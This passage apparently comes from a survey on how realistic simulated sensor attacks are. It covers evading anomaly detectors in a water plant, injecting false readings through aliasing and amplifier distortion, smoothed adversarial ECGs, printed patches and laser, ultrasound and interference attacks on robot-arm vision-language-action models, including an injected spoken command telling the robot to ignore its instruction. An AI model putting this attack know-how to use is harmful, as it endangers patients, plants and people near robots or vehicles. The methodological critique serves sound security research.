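|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those on one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old data works as well as any other method when the attacker controls all 82 sensors, but is worse than doing nothing when the attacker controls only 40. Every replayed value was a real past reading, so it was within the sensor's range and on one of its steps, but together the replayed values contradicted the sensors that the attacker didn't control. The effect was stronger in the simulated network, where replaying 25 of the 43 variables raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

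Erba and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. On WADI, replaying four sensors cut recall to 0.44, and in the simulated network, replaying the sensors of a single controller cut it from 0.60 to 0.36.

The iterative attack remained almost as effective when it could alter only a few sensors. Altering four brought recall down to 0.12, but the researchers had picked the sensors that the unconstrained attack changed most often, and an intruder would have to be very lucky to control those. Recall was also 0.12 when the attack could alter only the sensors on a single controller, which is more realistic because those sensors share a point of entry. That attacker still knew the detector's internals and could read the whole network's traffic. When the researchers also limited the learning-based attacker to reading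 only that controller's sensors, recall rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

They also ran the detector live on the testbed and manipulated the process in five ways. It caught four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the iterative or the learning-based attack concealed them. The attacker in this trial could alter every sensor, and the researchers simulated the interception. The trial shows that the attacks are fast enough to keep up with a running plant, but it doesn't test how limits on the attacker's access would affect them.

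### Readings in range that no available signal causes

Erba's attacker can write any number to a captured channel, but an attacker who has to act through the sensor usually can't. Passing the bounds is therefore necessary but not sufficient for physical feasibility.

Giechaskiel and colleagues distinguish three degrees of control. In an existential injection, the attacker disturbs the readings by more than the rounding error plus an allowance for noise, but does not control them. In a selective injection, the attacker makes the sensor output one chosen waveform, and in a universal injection, any waveform. The researchers tested their method on a smartphone's microphone by injecting the command "OK Google". This was a selective injection, so it does not show which other recordings the microphone could be made to output. A digital experiment that allows every in-range waveform assumes universal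 injection.

Amplifiers show how an attacker can have some control but not enough. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input v by a constant a₁. A real one adds distortion, of which the simplest part is a small squared term:

v_out = a₁v + a₂v²

If the attacker's signal is a fast oscillation v̂ sin(ωt), squaring it produces a steady offset of a₂v̂²/2 and an oscillation at twice the frequency. A later filter may remove the oscillations, but the offset remains. The attacker can change the size of the offset by changing the signal's strength, but its sign depends on a₂, a property of the amplifier. If a₂ is positive and the other distortions are negligible, the attacker can only raise the reading. A digital attack that needs a lower reading will then be impossible for this attacker, even though it passes the range check.

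### Signals out of range that cause ordinary readings

Researchers can also misapply a bound by placing it on the attacker's signal instead of the sensor's output. An accelerometer rated for ±2 g and slow movements won't report anything outside those limits, but stronger and faster vibrations can still change what it reports.

Saturation is one way this happens. When a signal exceeds what an amplifier or filter can handle, its output flattens at the limit, and Barua and Al Faruque note that the true input can't be recovered from it. The flattening is easy to spot if it reaches the sensor's output, but it may not. Xiao and colleagues point out that clipping an oscillation more on one side than the other also shifts its average.

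Suppose an accelerometer at rest measures 1 g of gravity, and a fast vibration swings the acceleration between −2 g and 4 g. The average is still 1 g. If an amplifier cuts off everything above 2 g and a filter then smooths out the vibration, the sensor reports a steady 0.49 g, which doesn't look suspicious. A researcher who limited the attacker's vibration to the rated ±2 g would have missed this attack.

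Fast signals can cause a similar problem through aliasing. Suppose the same sensor samples 100 times a second and vibrates at 5,005 Hz. Between one sample and the next, the vibration completes 50.05 cycles. The 50 whole cycles leave no trace, so each sample is only 0.05 of a cycle further on than the last, and 20 samples (a fifth of a second) trace out one full cycle. The stored numbers are exactly those of a 5 Hz vibration. In general, a signal of frequency f appears at

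fₐ = |f − k·fₛ|

where fₛ is the sampling rate and k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ. Here, that gives |5,005 − 50 × 100| = 5 Hz. This is how a sound far too high-pitched to resemble human movement can add a slow, false motion to an accelerometer's output.

The filter before the converter should prevent this, but real filters weaken fast signals without removing them. The simplest kind, with a cut-off at 50 Hz, reduces a 5,005 Hz signal about a hundredfold, so a vibration of 1 g would still leave 0.01 g in the output, about ten steps of the 12-bit converter. Steeper filters leave less. Converters also filter the signal somewhat, but Giechaskiel and colleagues note that their cut-off is often above the sampling rate, which is too high to prevent aliasing.

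Aliasing also makes the bandwidth constraint risky. Suppose an analogue filter before the converter has a cut-off of 25 Hz, so a researcher forbids anything above 25 Hz in x′. A 5,040 Hz vibration strong enough to get through the filter will appear at 40 Hz, which the constraint wrongly excludes. The constraint is safe if a digital filter removes frequencies above 25 Hz after sampling, because that filter removes aliased signals as well as true ones.

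The attacker may still lack precise control over the 5 Hz signal. If the sensor's clock runs 0.01% fast, it samples at 100.01 Hz, and the same vibration appears at 4.5 Hz instead of 5. An attack that depends on precise timing would drift out of step within a second or two. The bounds can't show this because both the 4.5 Hz and 5 Hz signals satisfy them.

The attacker's signal therefore needs its own model, separate from the limits on the output. Giechaskiel and colleagues provide one for signals that enter through the circuit. In simplified form, the feasible set is

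F = { A(s + n + C(v)) : |v(t)| ≤ V at all times }

Here v is the signal the attacker transmits, C describes how the circuit picks it up, s is the true signal and n is noise. A covers everything the converter does to the signal, including distortion, sampling and rounding. The only limit on the attacker is the peak voltage V. A researcher who uses this model searches over v instead of δ. Because A includes clipping, rounding and aliasing, every result fits the range and resolution of the output.

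Giechaskiel and colleagues say C is hard to predict mathematically, and suggest measuring it by sending a range of frequencies into the actual circuit. Even two circuits with the same components and layout area can respond differently to interference if their parts are placed differently on the board.

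## Limiting digital attacks to smooth signals

A trace can stay within a sensor's range and match its discrete output steps, yet jump between extremes from one sample to the next. Many researchers therefore also require signal smoothness, a limit on how fast a perturbation may change over time or across neighbouring pixels. They may want to ensure that a physical device can produce the signal, that a person won't notice it, or that an automatic detector won't flag it, but a limit that serves one of these purposes may not help with the other two.

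### Four ways to limit change

| Limit | Formula | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on successive differences | ∣δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁∣ ≤ c for every i | Any single jump larger than c | Constant jitter just below c |
| Total variation | Σ ∣δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁∣ ≤ T | Too much movement up and down overall | One large jump |
| Smoothing kernel | δ = θ ∗ K, with ∣θᵢ∣ ≤ ε | Isolated spikes and abrupt jumps of full height | Slow changes of up to ε |
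| Frequency limit | δ contains no frequency above f_c | Any ripple faster than f_c, however faint | Large, slow swings |

These limits usually apply to the perturbation δ, not the altered reading, because a true signal can be jagged. A healthy heartbeat, for example, contains a sharp spike.

The cap on changes between consecutive samples can rule out a perturbation that a total-variation limit allows, and vice versa. Suppose one perturbation of an accelerometer trace stays at 0 and then steps up to 0.1 g permanently, while another zigzags between +0.01 g and −0.01 g for 100 samples. The step's largest change and total variation are both 0.1 g. The zigzag never changes by more than 0.02 g at once, but its 99 changes add up to 1.98 g. A cap of 0.05 g therefore rules out the step and allows the zigzag, while a total-variation limit of 0.5 g does the reverse.

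Convolution, written ∗, replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using the weights listed in the kernel K. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the spike (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0). The attacker chooses θ, and the model receives the smoothed version. Most kernels weaken fast ripples but don't remove them, so without the cap on θ, an attacker could make up for the loss by enlarging θ.

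To limit a perturbation's frequencies, a researcher splits it into sine waves with a Fourier transform, deletes those above the cutoff f_c, and adds the rest back together.

### Easy signals that fail and hard ones that pass

A sine wave of amplitude A and frequency f, sampled fₛ times a second, changes from one sample to the next by at most

2A · sin(πf/fₛ)

Suppose an accelerometer takes 100 samples a second and a researcher caps the change at 0.02 g per sample. The attacker wants to add a sine wave of 0.05 g using a shaker, a platform that vibrates whatever is on it. The last column shows how far the platform must move either side of its resting position, which is the acceleration divided by (2πf)², where f is the sine wave's frequency.

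| Frequency | Largest change per sample | Within the cap? | Platform movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 0.00016 g | Yes | 5 m |
| 5 Hz | 0.016 g | Yes | 0.5 mm |
| 40 Hz | 0.095 g | No | 0.008 mm |

The cap rules out the 40 Hz wave, though an ordinary shaker can produce it by moving less than a hundredth of a millimetre. A much faster vibration could also produce the same readings through aliasing. Raising the cap to 0.095 g would allow the wave, but it would also allow nearly every other perturbation within ±0.05 g, since none of these can change by more than 0.1 g between consecutive samples.

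Whether a vibration passes also depends on the sampling rate. At 1,000 samples a second, the same 40 Hz vibration changes by at most 0.013 g per sample and passes, even though the attacker still has to produce the same vibration.

The 0.05 Hz wave is by far the smoothest of the three, but this attacker cannot deliver it because the platform would have to travel five metres in each direction. Someone who can pick up the device could deliver it easily by rocking it slowly, since tilting a level accelerometer by about 3° adds 0.05 g of gravity to a horizontal axis. The wave's feasibility therefore depends on the attacker's access, which no formula can determine from the trace alone.

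### Smooth attacks on heart recordings

The best-known smooth attack on a sensor trace targets the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's voltage from electrodes on the skin. Han, Hu and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. A 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, describes the method. They attacked a 13-layer network that had won a public competition in 2017. The network sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, and it was right about 88% of the time.

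Projected gradient descent fooled the network but left square-edged steps in the trace that a heart would not produce. Because the method uses only the sign of each gradient, many samples end up at +ε or −ε, and the perturbation jumps by as much as 2ε wherever the sign changes.

Smoothing the finished perturbation might have ruined the attack, so Han and colleagues built the smoothing into the search:

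x_adv = x + (1/5) · Σ θ ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

The sum runs over five Gaussian kernels, each with weights that follow a bell curve of width σᵢ. The kernels span 5 to 19 samples, or 17 to 63 milliseconds at the recordings' rate of 300 samples a second. The search started from the jagged perturbation and ran for another 40 rounds, adjusting θ to make the smoothed result raise the network's loss. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. Any wrong diagnosis counted, except that atrial fibrillation had to be misclassified as "normal".

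Two clinicians then compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged, on average, that the two recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. They also tried to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs, and were right 95% of the time with the jagged attack and 62% with the smooth one. Guessing would give 50%.

The published abstract describes the smooth examples as "invisible to human expert evaluation", which is a little too strong. The heart-rhythm specialist picked out 65%, and someone guessing would reach that score less than 1% of the time. Still, the smoothing clearly made the attack much harder to see.

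The study altered stored recordings, so no altered signal passed through an electrode. According to a Medical Xpress report, *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on data from a real device. When they added random noise to the successful examples and smoothed them again, they could still produce working attacks for 87.6% of the recordings, which is weak evidence that a physical attack could work. But an attacker's equipment may distort a signal in ways that random noise doesn't represent. For some of the frauds they describe, such as altering a recording to support an insurance claim, the attacker can edit the file directly, so the digital test is close to the real attack.

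Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, attacked a different network trained on the same public recordings. Their attack searches for a perturbation δ that changes the diagnosis while keeping the variance of its successive differences, var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁), low. This smoothness measure is zero for any straight ramp, however steep, although Chen and colleagues say it is zero only for a constant shift. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded almost every time with this measure, and 95% to 100% of the time when they limited the ℓ₂ norm instead.

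In 81% of comparisons, online workers judged the version made with the smoothness measure closer to the original recording than the ℓ₂ version. But three cardiologists gave every altered recording the same class as its original, whichever measure the attack had used, so their classifications don't show that smoothness mattered to them. They also noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise, so a perturbation can be visible without arousing suspicion.

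Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who sends interference into an ECG device during a measurement. They lacked the equipment to test this, so they simulated the conditions in software. They shifted each perturbation by random amounts, applied the filters that ECG devices use, and added the result to recordings that had not been used in the search. The success rate was 99.64%. The simulation still assumed that interference could produce any waveform the search generated, an ability that Giechaskiel and colleagues call universal injection.

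A smooth signal can also be filtered out before it reaches the model. ECG devices remove drift slower than about 0.05 Hz, which comes from things like poor electrode contact, so they would remove a slow drift added by an attacker even though it would score almost perfectly on the smoothness measure.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on hardware in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*. They designed short pulses, each meant to make a heartbeat look like one of two kinds of arrhythmia. In digital tests, the pulses worked on 65.4% of heartbeats for the first kind and 56.2% for the second. The team then recorded a volunteer through a chest electrode and injected 40 pulses over two minutes, repeating this ten times for each kind. On average, the classifier reported only about five more arrhythmic beats per run than without the attack for the first kind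 and three more for the second, or roughly 12% and 8% of the injections.

The researchers added the attack signal by wire, after the amplifier and just before the converter, so only the volunteer's heartbeat passed through the electrode. This is much easier than sending interference from across a room. The fall from 65% to 12% is not purely the effect of hardware, because the digital tests used public recordings and the physical ones used a new person. A matched comparison would have added the same pulses digitally to the volunteer's own recording. Ono and colleagues suspect that hardware noise and errors in fitting the pulses to the length of each heartbeat contributed to the fall.

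### What a printer and a camera can reproduce

An attacker who prints a patch and puts it in front of a camera loses fine detail and some colours on the way. Researchers usually represent the loss of detail with total variation. For an image p with N pixels, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses

TV(p) = (1/N) · Σ √((p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² + (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))²)

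which adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. The search receives a penalty proportional to this sum, so it tends to produce large patches of colour instead of speckle. Cameras have difficulty capturing sharp differences between adjacent pixels, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022). *Ti-Patch* (2024), an attack on software that rates video quality, adds the penalty because patches designed without it can depend on fine detail.

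Total variation doesn't take account of distance, though distance largely determines what a camera can resolve. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate the limit directly for a patch on a vehicle roof seen from the air:

ρ = Rg/s

R is the number of patch elements along one side, s is the length of that side, and g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. With 256 elements across 2 metres and 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, about seven elements fall within each pixel's width. The patch is only about 36 pixels across in the image, however finely the attacker prints it. From a lower altitude, the camera would resolve more of the pattern, but the pattern's total variation would not change.

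For colour, the usual limit is the non-printability score, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced in 2016 for printed glasses that fool face recognition. In the form that the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives, it is

NPS(p) = Σ min over c in C of ‖p(i, j) − c‖²

where C is a list of colours that a printer can produce. If the search picks pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), that pixel adds 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.26. The score is zero only if every pixel has a printable colour. Like total variation, it is normally a penalty that the search weighs against success, so a finished patch may still contain colours that the printer will get wrong.

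Results with printed objects vary widely. Three people wearing the printed glasses each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time, while attempts to impersonate a specific person succeeded between 16% and 88% of the time in the examples Sharif and colleagues highlight. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches never raised a detector's confidence in a false stop sign above the required 0.5. The paper attributes this to the restricted colours, but lighting, angle and distance can also weaken a printed patch.

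Most studies take C from a standard list and don't measure the printer they use. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then compared patches limited to the measured colours with patches that could use an even spread of digital ones. Limiting patches to the measured colours raised the attack's success on three of six models that label each pixel of an image and lowered it on two of four object detectors, though both kinds of patch barely affected the detectors. A digital test with a generic colour list can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success.

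The test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could only rule out rates above 13.3%.

### When the reasons for smoothness conflict

Signals that a device can deliver are often visible to people. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, explain that cameras struggle to capture the faint changes typical of digital attacks, so designers of physical attacks often make the changes visible on purpose. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) shows that a dimmer patch, which would attract less attention, can be more vulnerable to printing errors. When the researchers simulated errors of up to 20%, the success rate of a full-brightness patch fell from 89.4% to 83.3%, while that of a much dimmer patch fell from 74.2% to 27.3%.

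The heartbeat pulses of Ono and colleagues show that the three reasons for using smooth signals are distinct. The team kept the pulses within the frequencies that the device's filters pass, and limited their height so that the software that divides a recording into heartbeats would not count extra ones. The pulses could be delivered by wire and mostly got past the software. But they were larger and less smooth than those of Han or Chen, and the researchers expect that a specialist would find the trace suspicious.

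In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) design a change that a specialist is meant to see and misread. They add the same smooth pattern to every ECG, with no frequencies above 15 Hz and a height of up to 0.2 millivolts, about twenty times the usual limit in such attacks. The pattern imitates a sign of a heart attack, and 90.2% of the successful attacks produced that diagnosis. The paper reports that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but gives no numbers. If a cardiologist would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered trace, then the model's diagnosis is correct for that trace, and the attack is better described as forgery than as an adversarial example.

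This study also compared an attack smoothed during the search with a rival attack smoothed only afterwards. On a network the first attack had not been designed for, it succeeded 58.09% of the time, against 16.60% for the rival. The two attacks also used different search methods, so the timing of the smoothing may not account for the whole gap. On another network, the rival did slightly better.

Researchers disagree about which changes people notice. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* that slow shifts in level are the easiest to see, so their attack removes the low frequencies and keeps the high ones. Han and colleagues did the opposite. Both groups were reacting to square waves, which have abrupt edges and flat stretches at the wrong level. Han and colleagues have better evidence for ECGs because they tested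 their choice on clinicians, whereas Gu and colleagues measure visibility by the ℓ₂ norm. Neither choice shows which frequencies an attacker's equipment can produce.

An automatic detector can also catch smooth signals. Erba and colleagues replayed old readings on 40 of the waterworks' sensors, and although these were as smooth as real ones, they set off more alarms because they contradicted the readings from the other sensors. A detector could even flag a replacement accelerometer trace for being perfectly smooth, since a real accelerometer's output always contains some noise.

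Defence papers sometimes overlook these differences. *CPR* (2025), which proposes a more robust ECG model, says that smooth perturbations pose "a severe threat" because they mimic biological shapes. A clinician might therefore miss them, but an attacker must still get them into the recording. An attacker who does so by editing the file can also use perturbations that aren't smooth. Jia and Liao found that training a model only on smooth attacks left it with 2.98% robustness to ordinary gradient attacks, while training on ordinary attacks gave 90.2% robustness to smooth ones.

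## Simulated sensors, scenes and robots

Sensor bounds and smoothness limits test whether a false reading looks possible. Researchers can also use a simulator to test how a whole robot or car responds to that reading, without building the attack or risking a crash. The machine's own software runs as usual, while a program supplies some or all of its sensor data. In a closed-loop simulator, the machine's movements also change what it senses next.

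### The result of an attack and its cause

A researcher can simulate the result of a laser attack on a robot's camera by pasting a bright spot into each image. Simulating the result assumes that the attacker can cause the false reading, and tests only what the machine does next. To simulate the cause, the researcher models the beam, the lens, the image sensor and the camera's automatic exposure, and uses the image the model produces. If the model is accurate, simulating the cause can also reveal that the attacker can't produce the false reading.

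*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports the effect of adding a phantom second robot arm to scenes in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of tabletop tasks. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a robot's movements. With the extra arm present, a model called OpenVLA completed between 1% and 7% of the tasks in each set, and another called π0 completed 25% to 61%. An unexpected arm can therefore badly disrupt both models, but the simulation doesn't show how an attacker would make one appear. Khan and Hasan's phantom pedestrians, pasted into recorded driving data, have the same limitation.

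Some papers call such edits "physical". *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) includes blur, random noise and changes in brightness among its physical threats to robots, and applies each one to the image with a formula. To change the brightness, it multiplies the image by a number between 0 and 2. The same edit could represent a cloudy day, a failing lamp or an attack, and the formula doesn't relate the number to a light's strength or distance. For LiDAR, some researchers have fitted their simulated false points to measurements of real spoofing equipment.

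### Averaging over distance, angle and light

A printed patch that fools a camera from one position may fail from a step to the left. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by optimising an attack for its average success over many sampled conditions. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, use it to design patches that make robot arms fail:

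δ* = argmin over δ in C of E_{ξ∼T} [ L(π(ξ(x′), ℓ)) ]

Here x′ is the camera image with the patch δ in it, and ξ is a random change to that image, such as a rotation. T describes which changes can occur and how often, and E denotes the average over them. The robot's model π turns the changed image and the instruction ℓ into an action, L is a loss that falls as the attack works better, and C is the set of patches with printable colours. It is impossible to average over every possible change, so each round of the search draws a few at random, averages their gradients and uses the result to adjust the patch.

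The result depends heavily on what T contains. Suppose a search has to choose between two patches for a road sign, with these success rates:

| | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 98% | 40% | 6% | 48% |
| Patch B | 80% | 70% | 45% | 65% |

If T contains only the 5-metre distance, the search picks patch A and the researcher reports 98%, about twice patch A's average over the three distances. A researcher who then tests patch A on a real road and measures 48% will underestimate what an attacker could achieve with patch B, which a search over all three distances would have picked.

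Even with a complete T, the success rate is only an average. A 65% success rate could mean that the patch fools the detector in 65% of the frames on every drive, or in every frame on 65% of drives because it works only in certain light. In the first case, a car might still recognise the sign from the remaining 35% of frames, but in the second it could miss the sign throughout a cloudy day.

Yin and Zhang write that T may include changes of perspective and lighting and mild sensor noise, but the settings they list cover only rotation, shifting and resizing. The sizes range from 85% to 115% of the original, equivalent to moving the camera about 18% further away or 13% closer. In physical trials of the printed patches, they also varied the viewpoint and dimmed the lights by 30%, changes that the listed settings did not include.

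Researchers can also fail to vary the model under attack. Lu, Yu and colleagues note in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most existing patches overfit to a single model and fail in black-box settings. Averaging over camera angles doesn't help, because the search still tests every angle on the same model.

### How much a random patch accounts for

Robots fail at some tasks without any attack, and an unfamiliar object in view may make them fail more often. A test of an adversarial patch therefore needs control trials with no patch and others with an unoptimised patch. Yin and Zhang ran both controls in LIBERO, with 50 attempts at each task, and measured how often the robot failed.

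| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |

Optimising the patch's pattern accounts for 50.5 percentage points of OpenVLA's 100% failure rate. The model failed almost a quarter of the time without a patch, and a random patch added 26.3 points. For π0, a random patch added less than 5 points and optimisation added another 43, so almost all of the increase came from the optimised pattern.

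The new attack and an older one in the same comparison both made OpenVLA fail every time, so a test on OpenVLA alone would have made them look equally strong. On π0, the new attack caused failures 62.6% of the time and the older one 46.1%.

The team then ran 2,000 trials with a real robot arm, 100 for each combination of five tasks and four conditions. With the optimised patch present, the undefended model succeeded in 23.0% of trials, and the paper's proposed defence raised this to 67.4%. The conditions included trials without a patch but none with a random one, so the physical results can't separate the harm caused by the pattern from the harm caused by having a strange printed square on the table. The simulated control can't separate them reliably either, because its effect ranged from 5 to 26 points depending on the model.

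### Eight sensor attacks on a robot arm

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested hardware injection against the same kind of model. They recorded some real attacks, reproduced eight attacks in LIBERO, then tried all eight on a real robot arm. Six targeted cameras and two targeted microphones.

The team recorded four of the eight attacks on hardware before simulating them. They shone a laser at a camera and projected images onto a white background, saving the patterns that the camera recorded. They also sent noise into the robot's microphone with ultrasound, and spoken commands with ultrasound or a laser, and recorded the microphone's output. They based the other four simulations on earlier research. They used an existing simulation of the coloured stripes that a flickering laser causes, and imitated published examples of electromagnetic interference with a camera's data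 link, which can discolour strips of the image or join parts of different frames. They also simulated the blur that ultrasound causes by misleading a camera's stabiliser.

Even the recorded attacks become image edits in the simulator. Lu and colleagues describe laser light as adding to the light from the scene, which is physically correct, but their algorithm mixes the two images:

I′ = (1 − α)I + αP

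I is the original image, P is the recorded laser pattern and α is the strength of the attack, which is 0.9 at the strongest setting. Where the laser doesn't reach, P is 0. At that setting, mixing lowers a pixel there from a brightness of 100 out of 255 to 10, while adding the laser's light would leave it at 100. A real camera might also darken that part of the image, because automatic exposure reacts to bright light, but the amount would depend on the camera and not on α.

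The microphone attacks in the simulator are even simpler. For the noise attack, the researchers set the robot's instruction to "None", which assumes that the noise always makes speech recognition fail. For the spoken command attack, they added a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still.

The hardware trials used an arm with one camera facing the table, another on the gripper, and a microphone. Under each attack, each model made ten attempts to move a block. The table compares these trials with the simulation for π0 and its variant π0-fast. The simulated figures are averages over LIBERO's four sets of tasks, at the strongest attack setting where there was more than one.

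| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 86% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0/10 | 61% | 0/10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Interference, discoloured strips | 93% | 6/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Interference, misjoined frames | 76% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 76% | 3/10 | 78% | 0/10 |
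| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1/10 | 68% | 0/10 |
| Noise in the microphone | 18% | 0/10 | 38% | 3/10 |
| False spoken command | 78% | 9/10 | 86% | 9/10 |

Lu and colleagues see "strong alignment" between simulation and hardware, which is fair for some attacks, but the simulation was badly wrong about camera attacks on the two π0 models. In simulation, π0-fast still completed most of its tasks under all six camera attacks, but on the real arm it completed none in 60 attempts. Simulation and hardware did agree on the false spoken command, which did little harm to the π0 models in either setting and stopped OpenVLA-OFT almost completely in both. They also agreed on several attacks on OpenVLA, although OpenVLA completed only five of its ten attempts without any attack.

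Chance can't explain these gaps, even with only ten attempts. If π0's true success rate with misjoined frames were 76%, the probability of ten straight failures would be less than one in a million.

The robot's task also changed, which makes it harder to tell whether the simulation was inaccurate. The team retrained the models for the real arm on one hour of demonstrations of a single task, which may have left them more fragile than the models in LIBERO. The real signals may also have been stronger than the simulated versions, or disrupted the cameras in ways that the edits left out. For a matched comparison, researchers could rebuild the block task in the simulator and run the same retrained models there. They could also save the images from the attacked cameras and compare them with the simulated ones.

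In the simulator too, results depend heavily on the task. When its instruction was replaced with "None", OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in a set where the scene reveals what to do, but only 10% in a set where the same scene can come with different instructions. An attack success rate for microphone noise therefore means little without a description of the task.

The hardware trials did establish a system-level effect. Under attack, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

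Lu and colleagues also trained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked images as a defence. Against medium-strength blur, OpenVLA's success rate rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the set of tasks. But they tested the defended models only in the simulator, against the same six kinds of edit used in training. Because the simulated camera attacks were much milder than the real ones for some models, these results are weak evidence that the defence would work against a real laser.

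### Where simulated and real driving disagree

Researchers who study self-driving cars have measured the difference between simulation and reality, often called the reality gap, more directly. Their experiments involve no attacks, but they show how reliable the test equipment is.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks and compared four kinds of test:

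- In pure simulation, software supplies both the car and its sensor data.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves but receives simulated sensor data.
- In mixed reality, a real car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual objects to their data.
- In real driving, everything is physical.

They tested two driving systems: a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a LiDAR-style depth sensor. On an easy track, both systems succeeded in every kind of test. The table shows how often the systems failed in a new room and on a harder track, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

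| Track and system | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder track, camera | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Harder track, depth sensor | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| New room, camera | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| New room, depth sensor | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 | 0/3 |

On the harder track, the camera system did very poorly in simulation but was reliable in real driving, while the simulator made the depth-sensor system look reliable even though it failed half the time in real driving. Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as real driving in every row. The samples are small, and a difference as large as 0/8 against 4/8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but the detailed results support the same conclusion. The depth-sensor system stopped failing in real driving when the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles,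 so perception errors had caused the failures.

Using a real car with simulated sensor data corrected the simulator's large steering errors, which included underestimating the radius of left turns by 45%. But the camera system still failed all five runs, because its images were still artificial. This is a problem for anyone who simulates sensor attacks, because the attacks act on the part of the system that the simulator reproduced worst.

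Mixed reality has a particular weakness for attack research, although it looks like the best of the cheaper options. Software adds the virtual objects to the sensor data after digitisation, which is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the input. This is harmless in an ordinary safety test, where a virtual box represents a real box that anyone could put on the track, but in an attack test a virtual phantom represents a signal that an attacker may be unable to send. The method can therefore show how a real car would react to a phantom, but not whether someone could create it.

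Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They call a simulator's error false confidence when it misses real failures, and a false alarm when it reports failures that don't happen in reality. Of the studies, 94% reported some way of measuring or validating the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 used measurements from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic its images look can't show whether the car would crash in the same places in simulation and in reality.

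The review also warns that using real parts in a test doesn't prove that the result would match what happens in reality. It divides a test into six parts, each real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its position, its physical movement, and the computer that controls it. Attack papers could adopt this list and add the attacker's signal as a seventh part.

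Companies also combine the methods. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems, each at a different company. Some wanted to move more testing into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But they still considered physical tests necessary when sensor effects, delays or hardware behaviour are central to the question, as they are for most of the attacks covered here.

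### What a simulated camera leaves out

A simulation can overstate an attack by leaving out effects that would weaken the signal. If sunlight on a wall is 20 times as bright as a projector's image, the projected pattern changes the wall's brightness by at most 5%. The camera's exposure control can't increase that proportion, because it brightens or darkens the wall and the pattern together. A simulation that overlays the pattern at 50% opacity therefore makes it far more visible than it would be on the real wall. In a real camera, random noise may also hide a faint pattern, and movement may blur its details.

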